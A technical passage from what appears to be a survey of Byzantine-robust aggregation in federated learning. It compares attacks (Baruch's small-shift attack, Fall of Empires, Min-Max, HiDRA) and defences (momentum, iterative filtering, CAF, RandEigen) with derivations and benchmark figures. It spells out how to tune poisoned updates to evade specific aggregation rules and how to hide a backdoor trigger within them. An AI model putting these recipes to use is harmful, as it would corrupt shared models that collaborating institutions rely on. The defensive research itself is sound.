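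Wang and colleagues also tested the two remedies against the long-vector attack with 30% bad clients. Bucketing failed, as expected when more than a quarter of the clients are bad. Nearest-neighbour mixing improved several rules when up to about 60% of the data was sorted, but those rules failed above 80%.

Real collaborations can be much smaller than these simulations. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules on medical data from four to six hospitals or regions. With one bad hospital out of four, there are too few workers for Krum, the trimmed mean is identical to the median, and bucketing would leave only two groups. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping gave the least influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual model updates. In the heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the patients, but in the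 breast-cancer and skin-lesion data the rules tended to discount larger institutions.

Weighting hospitals by their number of patients caused a different problem. One centre held 53.4% of the skin-lesion images, so the weighted median and the weighted geometric median returned that centre's update, and both failed when that centre was the attacker.

Malkani also retrained without the attacking hospital to separate the damage done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, rules that ignore data size lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data were missing and 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. Someone who compared only with clean training would have attributed both losses to the rules.

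### Measuring the cost without an attacker

In a run where every worker is honest, the server can compute the true average gradient and measure how far the aggregation rule's output is from it.

1. Train with the plain mean and with the robust rule on the same batches, keeping f at the value planned for real use. Repeat with several random seeds. Malkani used 20, and in five clean runs on the heart data accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so a single pair of runs could not reveal a cost of one point.
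2. Compare accuracy for each worker and each class. A loss of one point overall can be a loss of ten points for a worker with a tenth of the test data.
3. At several points in training, subtract the plain average from the rule's output at the same parameters, and average this difference over many batches. Random noise cancels and bias remains. If the difference is as long as the average gradient and points against it, the rule has stopped making progress. In the ten-worker example, this happens to the median at θ = 0, where the average gradient is −3 and the median is 0.
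4. Repeat the third check with larger batches. If the difference shrinks, skewed noise caused it, and larger batches are a remedy. If it stays the same, the workers' data differ. Mixing may then help, or a smaller f if the server can justify one.
5. Train with the plain mean but leave out the workers that did worst under the robust rule. If the rule serves them no better than leaving them out, it is discarding their data.

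Whether to use a robust rule depends on how likely an attack is. If the rule loses C points of accuracy without an attack and saves D points during one, it raises expected accuracy only if the probability of an attack exceeds C/(C + D). With C = 3 and D = 20, this threshold is about 13%. The value of D should come from an attack the workers could actually carry out. When workers hold different data, D can be negative for an attack that uses wrong labels, meaning the rule lowers accuracy even during the attack.

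## Testing a rule with small coordinated perturbations

The accuracy a robust rule preserves depends on the attack. Attacks that send enormous vectors are the easiest to withstand. Harder attacks send vectors that lie among the honest workers' vectors but are all shifted slightly in the same direction.

### Why bounded influence does not stop them

A bad worker can't move the median further by sending a more extreme value, because only the side on which the value falls matters. If a fifth of the values in one coordinate are bad and all lie on the high side, the median of normal data moves up by 0.32σ, compared with 0.14σ for a tenth. The shift is the same whether the bad values lie 0.33σ or a million σ above the honest mean. Since 37% of the honest values also lie more than 0.33σ above the mean, a bad value at 0.33σ can't be distinguished from an honest one by its size.

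The shift is small in one coordinate at one step, but across all d coordinates it moves the aggregate by 0.32σ√d, and the attacker can repeat it at every step. With 50 workers, the median's sampling noise is about 0.2σ per coordinate. This noise changes sign at random, so over T steps it adds up to about 0.2σ√T, while a shift of constant sign adds up to 0.32σT. The shift is 1.6 times the noise after one step, 16 times after 100 steps and 160 times after 10,000, unless the curvature of the loss pulls the parameter back first.

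The attack loses this advantage if its direction changes from step to step. *PoisonedFL* (2024) reports that many published attacks partly cancel themselves out over a training run for this reason, and proposes an attack that keeps its direction consistent across rounds.

### A shift of z standard deviations

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, turned this weakness into a simple attack. In every coordinate j, each bad worker sends

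μ_j + z·σ_j,

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The bad workers can estimate both from gradients they compute honestly on their own data, so they need not see anyone else's vectors.

To control the median, the bad workers need a majority of all values to be at or beyond their own, so at least s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest values must lie farther out. Baruch and colleagues therefore choose the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 50 workers, 24 of them bad, s is 2, (n − s)/n is 0.96 and z is 1.75.

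The formula is only approximate, because only 26 of the 50 workers are honest. With normal noise, two or more honest values exceed 1.75σ in only 28% of coordinates. The attack is only a little weaker in the rest, because the median then falls on the highest honest values. On average, the median moves by about 1.56σ, compared with 1.76σ if the attacker's values were infinite.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They first shifted every worker's values, with no defence, to measure the damage from shifts of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% without a shift to 28.4% at 0.5σ, 20.9% at 1σ and 17.5% at 1.5σ. On MNIST, an easier task, it fell only from 96.1% to 77.8% at 1.5σ.

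In the next test, 20% of the workers were bad and z was 1. The table gives the reported drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy as a share of the original 59.6%, next to the shift per coordinate expected from ten bad workers if the noise is normal. The estimate for Bulyan assumes that all ten bad vectors pass Bulyan's first stage. The trimmed mean in this test averages the n − 2f values nearest the median.

| Rule | Estimated shift per coordinate | Drop in accuracy | Accuracy after the drop |
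|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2σ | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | about 20% |

Accuracy falls as the estimated shift grows, and the accuracies are close to those measured when every worker is shifted. Krum's 20% nearly equals the 20.9% that Baruch and colleagues measured with all workers shifted by 1σ, as expected if Krum returned a bad vector at almost every step. With only 5% of the workers bad, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

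The plain mean did best because it reduces the shift to ε·z standard deviations. This result doesn't justify using the mean, because the attacker can have one worker send a huge vector while the others send the small shift.

Bad workers can use the same room for small changes to hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen trigger. They train a model to answer "class 0" whenever a bright square appears in the corner of an image, then pull each parameter back to within z standard deviations of the honest mean. With z = 0.2 and 12 of 51 workers bad, the trigger worked on 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 test images under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under the mean. Accuracy on normal images fell by 4 to 8 points under the robust rules.

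### Why Krum prefers the bad vector

Krum's weakness against one large coordinate also applies to small shifts in every coordinate. The expected squared distance between two honest vectors is 2dσ², because both carry noise. The bad vector has none, so its expected squared distance to an honest vector is only

(1 + z²)·dσ².

This is smaller than 2dσ² whenever z is below 1. Baruch and colleagues made the point only in words, arguing that in high dimensions even the best honest vector is far from the mean in some coordinates, so a vector with a small error in every coordinate can beat it.

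Identical copies again lower the score. With ten bad workers among 51, a bad vector's 39 nearest neighbours are nine copies and 30 honest vectors, so its score is 30(1 + z²)dσ². An honest vector's score is 78dσ² when z is at least 1. The bad vector has the lower score for any z up to 1.26. At z = 1, as in the CIFAR-10 test, its score is 60dσ².

Real noise can be more favourable to the attacker than the noise in this model. With 12 bad workers among 51, the same calculation gives a limit of z = 1.36, but Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the bad vector on MNIST at z = 1.5.

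Two later attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, set the size of the shift directly from distances between vectors. Min-Max moves the bad vector as far as possible in a chosen direction while keeping its largest distance to any honest vector within the largest distance between two honest vectors. For normal noise in many dimensions, this means a shift of length t must satisfy dσ² + t² ≤ 2dσ², so t can reach σ√d, the length of Baruch's shift at z = 1. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances in the same way and allows nearly the same length, so these attacks differ mainly in direction.

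### Aiming the shift against the gradient

Baruch's attack adds a positive shift in every coordinate, whatever the sign of the gradient, so some of the shifts may even help training. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, aimed the bad vectors directly against the true gradient g. They observed that most robustness guarantees limit the distance between the aggregate and g, whereas gradient descent needs the aggregate to point in roughly the right direction:

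⟨g, E[A(g_1, …, g_n)]⟩ ≥ 0.

Near the end of training g is short, and an aggregate within the permitted distance of g can point the opposite way.

For the median, Xie and colleagues considered the largest possible number of bad workers, f out of n = 2f + 1. If the true gradient is positive in some coordinate, the bad workers all send values below every honest one, so the median is the smallest of the f + 1 honest values. In their example, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the bad ones are −4 and −2, which gives a median of −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.1. For any noise distribution with standard deviation at least σ, the smallest honest value is on average at least σ/√f below the mean. The expected median therefore has the wrong sign in every coordinate where the gradient is smaller than σ/√f, which is 0.29σ with 25 workers, 12 of them bad. For normal noise the attack is much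 stronger than this bound guarantees, because the smallest of 13 values is on average 1.67σ below the mean.

Much smaller attacks also work. Suppose the true gradient g has length 10σ, the model has a million parameters, and ten of 50 workers send −g. Each coordinate of g is then about 0.01σ, far below the noise. The mean of all the vectors is 0.6g, so training continues in the right direction with shorter steps. In each coordinate, the ten identical values fall near the middle of the honest ones, so the median is exactly the attackers' value in about 85% of coordinates. Krum returns −g because the squared distance from −g to an honest vector is about 1,000,400σ², while honest vectors are about 2,000,000σ² apart.

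Xie and colleagues also proved that Krum can pick a bad vector when the honest noise is no larger than the gradient. They take n = 2f + 3 and let every bad worker send −a times the honest average, for a small positive a. Each bad vector's neighbour list then contains f − 1 copies of itself and only two honest vectors, so its score stays bounded as the number of workers grows. An honest vector's score keeps growing because it is the sum of f + 1 distances that are all greater than zero. If the honest vectors are spread out enough, Krum therefore picks a bad vector once there are more than 2(a + 2)²/a² + 2 honest workers, which is 20 for a = 1 and 884 for a = 0.1.

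### Searching for the worst input

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem and solved it for each of four robust rules. They also adapted two defences from work on poisoned data. One stopped the attacks in some cases, but neither was reliable.

For a coordinate-wise rule, the attacker's problem splits into d easy ones. In each coordinate, the attacker pushes against the honest gradient, far enough to get the full shift. For Krum, the coordinates interact through the distances between gradients, so the attacker must search for the longest shift that Krum still accepts.

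Schroth and colleagues found a general recipe in the sensitivity curve, which they extend to several identical bad vectors. If Y is the set of honest vectors and Z contains P copies of a vector z, the extended curve is

SC(Y, Z) = N·[A(Y ∪ Z) − A(Y)],

where N is the total number of vectors. The distance that the attack moves the aggregate is the length of this curve divided by N. The best attack with identical vectors is therefore the z at which the curve is longest, and an attacker who can evaluate the rule can find it by search. For the plain mean the curve grows without limit, so the search chooses the largest value available. Schroth and colleagues interpret Baruch's attack as an approximate version of this search, which uses the normal distribution to guess where the curve is high.

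The worst input depends heavily on the rule, as the example from the discussion of Krum shows. That example has two bad workers and honest values of 0, 1, 2, 3.5 and 4, which average 2.1.

| Both bad values | Mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.36 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1.21 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.93 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.36 | 3.5 | 2 |

Krum's error is only 0.1 at −10 and 10, but it is 2.1 at −1, the largest for any rule in the two middle rows. A tester who tried only −10 and 10 would therefore wrongly conclude that Krum is nearly perfect. The median's error is the same at 5 and 10.

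The search covers only attacks in which all f workers send the same vector, so it can miss a more damaging attack in which they send different vectors. The damage it finds is therefore a lower bound on what f workers can do in one step.

Many inputs can be equally bad in one step, as 5 and 10 are for the median, and in many dimensions they can push in different directions. Choosing among them at random wastes much of the attack, because the pushes partly cancel. Schroth and colleagues therefore maximise the combined effect of two successive steps. If s is the curve at the previous step and s′ the curve at the current one, then

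‖s + s′‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖s′‖² + 2‖s‖·‖s′‖·cos(s, s′).

The first term is already fixed, so the attacker maximises the other two by making a large push in the same direction as the previous one.

### What a record of past steps adds

The lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues implies that no rule can remove this accumulated error if it ignores which worker sent which vector. A one-parameter example shows why.

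Suppose that all the workers are honest and each gradient equals μθ, except that with a small probability p it equals μθ − σ/√p. The variance is just under σ², and the average gradient is zero at θ = σ√p/μ. Now suppose instead that every honest gradient equals μθ, so the optimum is 0, and that the bad workers send μθ − σ/√p about as often as it appeared in the first case. The server receives the same mixture of vectors, so any method that ignores who sent what must miss one of the two optima by at least σ√p/(2μ), for an excess loss of at least pσ²/(8μ). The argument requires that the number of shifted vectors almost never exceed f in any step, so p has to be somewhat below ε. This is why the theorem requires enough bad workers relative to the logarithm of the number of steps.

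A record of which worker sent each vector distinguishes an attack from honest variation. Under attack, the odd vectors keep coming from the same f workers, whereas they come from different workers each time when all the workers are honest.

Worker momentum uses this difference without storing anything on the server. Each honest worker i sends a running average of its own gradients,

m_i ← (1 − β)·g_i + β·m_i,

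and the server applies a robust rule to the m_i. The noise in different steps is independent, so averaging reduces its variance by the factor (1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.9 the standard deviation falls from σ to 0.23σ, and at β = 0.99 to 0.07σ. A constant shift does not shrink when a worker averages it, so a bad vector 1σ from the honest mean, which was inconspicuous among raw gradients, is now more than four standard deviations out at β = 0.9.

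An attacker who knows β will send a smaller shift. When a fifth of the workers are bad, the median still moves by 0.32 standard deviations of the values workers send, but that is now 0.07σ instead of 0.32σ. Server momentum does not reduce the shift this way, because it averages the aggregates after the bias has entered them.

The price is delay, since with β = 0.99 a worker's average reflects roughly its last 100 gradients, most of them computed at older parameters. The parameters must therefore move slowly. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lη, so smaller learning rates go with longer memory. With workers that draw from the same data, the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps is then of order

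σ·√((1/n + ε)/T),

where σ² now bounds the variance of a whole gradient. This bound falls to zero as training continues, unlike the permanent error of methods without memory. For 25 workers with a fifth of them bad, 1/n + ε is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the bound needs about six times as many steps to reach the same value.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested momentum with ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Five of the 25 workers were malicious, or 11 in the inner-product attack. Each worker used only 32 images per step, which makes gradients noisier and attacks harder to detect. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, especially against the attacks of Baruch and of Xie. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every run.

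Adding noise to the honest vectors has the opposite effect. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) point out in *GISKARD* that robust aggregation becomes weaker when clients add privacy noise to their own updates. If a client adds noise with standard deviation 2σ to a gradient whose own noise is σ, the total noise is 2.24σ, and the shift that a bad client can hide grows by the same factor. Their system therefore adds the noise during aggregation, inside a cryptographic computation of the median that keeps individual updates secret.

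### Test results from 2026

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares seven rules with nine of 25 clients malicious. All clients drew from the same data distribution. The six attacks were Baruch's attack with z = 1, inner-product manipulation with vectors ten times as long as the honest mean, Min-Max, Min-Sum, PoisonedFL, and Sine, which exploits defences based on similarity. The tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (ten types of clothing), and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives the final accuracy under each rule's mildest and worst attack on CIFAR-10, and under its worst attack on the other two tasks.

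| Rule | CIFAR-10, mildest attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | Fashion-MNIST, worst attack | Purchase, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.8% | 10.0% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Krum | 57.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Bulyan | 57.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| DnC | 59.9% | 51.3% | 80.3% | 81.8% |
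| CRAFT | 58.8% | 54.1% | 82.9% | 81.1% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on the two image tasks. On CIFAR-10, each of the first five rules falls to that level under some attack, and Krum and Bulyan also reach about 57% under another. DnC, which searches for suspicious directions and removes the clients that stand out along them, held up in every case, but it requires the number of bad clients as an input. In CRAFT, the method Shome and Eiers propose, the server compresses and decompresses every update, measures how the update changes, and gives less weight to clients whose updates change differently from the majority's.

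The results also show that the plain mean's advantage against small shifts depends on the task, contrary to the impression from 2019. Under Baruch's attack on CIFAR-10, the mean again beat the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, with 52.3% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it had the lowest accuracy of all seven rules under the same attack, 55.3%, while Krum reached 89.1%.

Wang and colleagues tested weaker attacks on CIFAR-10. Four of the 25 clients were malicious, and all honest clients used momentum with β = 0.9. The researchers assigned 40% of the images to clients in order of label. The table compares an attack that sends random normal vectors with two coordinated attacks, and its last column gives the lowest result across all six attacks. The inner-product vectors were much longer than the honest ones in this test.

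| Rule | Random vectors | Baruch's attack | Inner product | Worst of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 72.1% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.5% | 66.7% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.8% | 57.8% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Krum | 51.2% | 39.9% | 46.0% | 39.9% |
| Huber rule | 71.9% | 70.7% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Truncated-quadratic rule | 71.8% | 69.1% | 68.2% | 68.2% |

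The geometric median looks as good as any rule against random vectors, but it loses another 19 points under Baruch's attack, even with momentum. The Huber rule loses little to the small shift but 30 points to the long vectors.

The worst-case figures here are the minimum of each row. Wang and colleagues report 62.0% as the trimmed mean's worst case, although their own entry for the inner-product attack is 46.8%. It is worth recomputing such columns before ranking rules by them.

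### Setting up a fair test

A rule's score means little unless we know what information the attacker had. The weakest realistic attacker knows only the current model and the bad workers' own data, which is enough for Baruch's attack when all workers hold similar data. A stronger attacker also sees the honest vectors, as the Byzantine model assumes, and the strongest knows the rule and its settings as well. The PoisonedFL paper criticises attacks that need the honest clients' updates as impractical. The strongest attacker is still the right default for judging a defence, because a defence should work even if an attacker learns the rule.

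The attacker's knowledge of the rule matters most for new defences, which older attacks do not target. Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with an attacker who tried many lengths for the inner-product vector and used the one that did the most damage after CRAFT had assigned its weights. This barely changed the results on CIFAR-10 and Purchase but clearly worsened them on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker could vary only the vector's length, so a search that also varied its direction might do more damage. Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LIBRA*, replace the distances in Krum and Bulyan with distances between short summaries that each client computes from its own model. They tested four backdoor and label attacks but left attackers who forge the summary to future work. This is a serious gap, because a malicious client controls the summary it sends to the server for comparison.

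The tester also has to tune each attack for each rule. In the calculation for ten bad workers among 51, the damage to Krum grows with z up to 1.26 and then disappears, the damage to the median is the same for every z above about 0.32, and the damage to the mean keeps growing. A single fixed z would therefore favour some rules over others, as would a single learning rate, batch size or momentum. Small batches make the gradients noisier and the attack harder to detect, so results with large batches can make a rule look safer than it will be in use.

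The choice of ε can reverse the conclusion. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a critical evaluation of poisoning attacks on production federated learning, finds that they do little harm when the attacker controls only a very small share of the clients. At ε = 0.001, bad values can shift the median of normal data by about 0.00125σ, compared with 0.32σ at ε = 0.2. If the server draws 50 clients per round from a large population in which 0.1% are bad, about 95% of rounds contain no bad client. Most published tests set ε between 10% and 45%. Their results are a poor guide to an app with millions of users, but the range suits a handful of hospitals, where one bad participant among four is already 25%.

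A useful test runs each rule at several shares ε of bad workers, including zero and the share expected in practice, and sets the number of bad workers separately from the number f that the server assumes. For each ε, the tester runs the whole training with every attack and several random seeds, averages the final model's accuracy over the seeds, and reports the lowest average across attacks. Baruch and colleagues instead report the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which a server could find only with a trusted test set.

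The tester cannot tell from accuracy alone why a rule failed. At a few points in training, the tester can also compute the inner product of the aggregate with the average honest gradient, divided by that gradient's squared length. A value near 1 means the rule makes full progress. The mean scores 0.6 when a fifth of the workers send −g. A negative value means the attack has reversed the step, even if the aggregate is still within the distance the rule's guarantee allows.

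## Limiting bias when there are millions of parameters

Small coordinated shifts defeat the median and Krum because they look ordinary in every coordinate and in every distance between vectors, but they are large along one direction. Suppose each coordinate of an honest vector has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and every bad vector lies 0.33σ above the honest mean in each of a million coordinates. Along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together, the bad vectors are 330σ from the honest mean, while the honest noise still has a standard deviation of only σ. A server can therefore detect the attack by finding the direction in which the vectors vary most.

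### The largest variance in any direction

Let λ be the largest variance of the honest vectors along any direction. It is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, the d × d table of the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. The corresponding eigenvector gives the direction of largest variance.

The goal is a rule whose bias is at most a constant times √(ελ), regardless of dimension. If λ = σ² and a fifth of the vectors are bad, √(ελ) is 0.45σ, while the median's bias can reach about 320σ with a million parameters. Zhu and colleagues point out that the worst-case error of the geometric median, like that of coordinate-wise rules, is at least of order √(εdλ).

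Gaucher and colleagues describe a version of the robustness coefficient that divides the squared error by λ, the largest variance of the honest vectors in any direction, instead of by their total variance. They note that this may improve guarantees by a factor of √d for a model with d parameters. The gain is much smaller when there are far fewer workers than parameters, because the vectors of h honest workers vary in at most h − 1 perpendicular directions and their total variance is therefore at most (h − 1)λ. With 90 honest workers, the bound on the error can shrink by a factor of at most √89, about 9.4, however large the model is.

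This happens because λ is large in a small sample. For independent normal noise, the largest sample variance of n vectors in any direction is about σ²(1 + √(d/n))². With 100 vectors and a million parameters, that is about 10,000σ², even though the true variance in every direction is σ².

### Why a small variance guarantees a small bias

Dimension-free rules rest on a fact about any two sets of points. Let A and B have equal size, share all but a fraction ε of their points, and have variance at most λ in every direction. Let C be the shared points, and let g be the gap, along some direction u, between the mean of C and the mean of the rest of A. Splitting A into these two groups shows that its variance along u is at least ε(1 − ε)g², so

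g ≤ √(λ/(ε(1 − ε))).

The mean of A lies εg from the mean of C, which is at most √(λε/(1 − ε)). The same holds for B. Now let u be the direction from one mean to the other:

‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖ ≤ 2√(λε/(1 − ε)).

The bound does not depend on the dimension, because the proof uses only the variance along the line joining the two means. At ε = 0.1, the means are at most 0.67√λ apart.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) introduces a rule that uses this fact directly. Among all subsets of n − f vectors, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) picks the one whose largest variance is smallest, and returns its mean. The honest vectors form one of the candidates, so the chosen subset has variance at most λ in every direction. Any two such subsets share at least n − 2f vectors, and the argument above then gives

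squared error ≤ 4λ · f/(n − 2f).

This is four times the smallest value any rule can achieve, because the lower limit f/(n − 2f) comes from an arrangement on a single line, where λ equals the total variance. SMEA needs no estimate of λ, but for n = 100 and f = 10 it has to compare 17 trillion subsets, the same number that made a similar search impractical in the discussion of Krum.

### Filtering, step by step

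Iterative filtering reaches a bound of the same kind without searching through subsets. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the algorithm returns the plain mean if the covariance matrix has no large eigenvalue, and otherwise removes outliers along the top eigenvector. A common version changes weights instead of removing vectors outright:

1. Give every vector weight 1.
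2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance, and find the direction v of largest variance.
3. If the variance along v is at most a threshold ξ, return the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise, compute each vector's squared distance τ_i from the mean along v, and multiply its weight by 1 − τ_i/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest of these distances.
5. Go back to step 2.

The filter works because bad vectors cannot move the mean far without raising the variance. To shift the mean by b in some direction, a share ε of the vectors must lie b/ε from the honest mean on average, which adds at least b²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance in that direction. At ε = 0.1, a shift of 5√λ adds 225λ. Whenever the variance along v is many times λ, bad vectors account for most of the sum of the τ_i, so step 4 takes more weight from them than from honest vectors. The bad vectors have a total weight of f, so the honest ones lose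 less than f before the filter stops.

The server has to find v again in every round because attackers can split up and push in several perpendicular directions. DnC held up in the 2026 comparison in the previous section, but Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* that an attacker who knows the method can place vectors outside the one direction it checks.

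In one round with the five honest values from 0.8 to 1.2 and a sixth value of 100, the mean is 17.5. The sixth value is farthest from the mean, so its weight falls to zero, while each honest value keeps about 96% of its weight. The weighted mean is then 1.0001, compared with 1.05 for the median and the trimmed mean.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold below λ would make the filter discard honest vectors even without an attack. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, report that earlier work recommends values of ξ between √20 ≈ 4.5 and 9 times λ. The server has to estimate λ from clean data, which it may not have.

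An attacker can exploit the gap between λ and ξ. In the six-value example, λ is 0.02, so a threshold of 9λ is 0.18. A sixth value of 2.08 raises the variance to just under that threshold, so the filter stops immediately and returns the plain mean, 1.18. Its error is 0.18, more than three times the median's.

The threshold also has to grow when there are few vectors. Zhu and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies it by 1 + d·log(d/δ)/(nε), where δ is the allowed failure probability. For 100 clients, ten of them bad, and a million parameters, this factor is at least 1.4 million. The ten bad vectors could then move the mean by about 660σ without triggering the filter, compared with 140σ for the median. Normal noise requires a much smaller factor, but the example shows that with few clients, the threshold used in a proof can make the error bound depend on the dimension again.

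*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) avoids the threshold with the covariance bound-agnostic filter (CAF). CAF repeats steps 2 and 4 until the total weight drops below n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from the round with the smallest top eigenvalue. The server needs to know only f. Gaucher and colleagues give CAF's squared error as order f/(n − 2f) times λ, the same order as SMEA. With the sixth value at 2.08, CAF reduces that value's weight to zero in the first round and returns 1.01.

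Allouah and colleagues designed CAF for training in which workers add privacy noise to their gradients. This noise has a large total variance, but the variance is spread evenly over all directions, so a rule whose error depends on λ suits it better than one whose error depends on the total variance.

### HiDRA: an attack on filtering in chunks

For a model with 1.7 million parameters, the covariance matrix has 2.9 trillion entries, or about 12 terabytes at four bytes each. Computing the exact eigenvector takes on the order of d³ operations for d parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and at that rate 1.7 million parameters would take about 23 years. Implementations therefore split each vector into chunks of about 1,000 coordinates, filter each chunk separately, and join the results.

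HiDRA, the attack that Choudhary and colleagues built, exploits both the chunks and the threshold. In each chunk, all bad vectors sit at the same point, displaced from the honest mean towards zero and beyond. The attacker chooses the distance so that the variance in that direction comes out just under ξ, and the filter removes nothing. If λ is the largest honest variance in the chunk, the chunk's mean moves by

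√ε · √((ξ − λ)/(ε + (1 − ε)²)).

With ε = 0.2 and ξ = √20·λ, the error in a single chunk is 0.91√λ, which is of the order that theory allows, so the attack only confirms that the bound is tight. But the errors of separate chunks are perpendicular, so c chunks give a total error of 0.91√(cλ). A model with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, and its total error is 41 times the error in one chunk. With a fixed chunk size, c is proportional to the number of parameters d, so the bias is again of order √(εd).

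They tested the HiDRA attack on image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and data spread evenly among the clients. The networks had 320,000 parameters for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1.7 million for CIFAR-10. Against chunked filtering, HiDRA cut MNIST accuracy from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points. An attacker who saw only the malicious clients' own data still reduced accuracy by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. With 10% of clients malicious, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

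Chunking may not explain all of this damage. The table compares the bias of three rules for 1.7 million parameters and ε = 0.2, assuming independent normal noise. Both filters are tested against HiDRA, with ξ set to √20 times the largest variance among n honest vectors.

| Quantity | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise of the clean mean | 130σ | 13σ |
| Worst bias of the coordinate-wise median | 415σ | 415σ |
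| Bias of filtering in chunks of 1,000 | 156σ | 49σ |
| Bias of filtering the whole vector | 119σ | 13σ |

Filtering the whole vector rather than chunks reduces the bias almost fourfold with 10,000 clients, but by only a quarter with 100 clients, because λ is already large in such a small sample. At that scale, much of the bias an attacker can introduce comes from the threshold. The tested implementation also used the same upper estimate of λ, 10⁻⁵, for every chunk, so an attacker could introduce even more bias in chunks with little natural variance.

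A defender who looks for HiDRA can easily spot it. Choudhary and colleagues say they did not design it to be stealthy and that a specialised defence could detect its signature.

### Is the computing cost a fundamental barrier?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental, because any rule with a dimension-free bound can be used to find a direction of largest variance. Their proof starts with honest vectors drawn from a spherical normal distribution. It adds bad vectors of similar length along two perpendicular directions, half on each, so that the difference between those directions is the direction of largest variance. To recover the two directions, one subtracts the robust rule's output from the plain mean and finds the vectors that point most strongly along the result. This extra work is close to linear in the size of the data, so a fast robust rule would give a fast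 method for finding the direction of largest variance on these inputs. They know of no method for general inputs faster than order d³.

The reduction itself is sound, but the d³ figure only matters when there are more vectors than parameters. Put the n vectors, minus their mean, in the rows of an n × d matrix X. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n. The much smaller n × n matrix XXᵀ holds the inner products between pairs of vectors. If w is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue ρ, then

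XᵀX(Xᵀw) = Xᵀ(XXᵀw) = ρ·Xᵀw,

so Xᵀw is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. The server can find w in the small matrix and recover the direction of largest variance exactly. For n = 100 and d = 1.7 million, the inner products take about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, compared with 4.9 × 10¹⁸ for d³.

The server computes the inner products only once, because changing the weights or the mean needs only arithmetic on the 100 × 100 matrix, about a million operations per round. It also doesn't need to hold the full vectors in memory, since the inner product of two long vectors is the sum of the inner products of their chunks. It can load 1,000 coordinates at a time, add up the small matrices, and filter the whole vector at the end. The total computation is about the same as for Krum.

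In footnotes, Choudhary and colleagues give the running time of approximate methods as n²d and the best known running time for their construction as the smaller of n²d and d³. Even n²d is an overestimate for that construction. Its two largest variances are close to εd/2 and (1 − ε)εd/2, so power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by X and then by Xᵀ, shrinks the error to 1 − ε times its previous size on each pass. At ε = 0.2, 50 passes reduce the error about 70,000-fold, and each pass takes only about 2nd multiplications.

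The n²d running time becomes a problem when a server filters thousands of per-example gradients. Zhu and colleagues mention robust estimators from 2019 whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, but Choudhary and colleagues describe practical drawbacks of both. One takes time proportional to nd/ε⁶, where 1/ε⁶ is 15,625 at ε = 0.2, and depends on a solver that Choudhary and colleagues do not know how to run efficiently in high dimensions. The other requires as input the number of directions the attacker has corrupted.

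### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues proposed RandEigen in 2025. It changes filtering in two ways. It finds the direction of largest variance with a randomised method that takes little compute, and it stops when the variance stabilises instead of when it crosses a threshold.

The server first multiplies every vector by one random matrix, which shortens it from d numbers to about 100·log d, or 1,400 for a model with 1.7 million parameters. Such a projection roughly preserves lengths and distances. In each round, the server then

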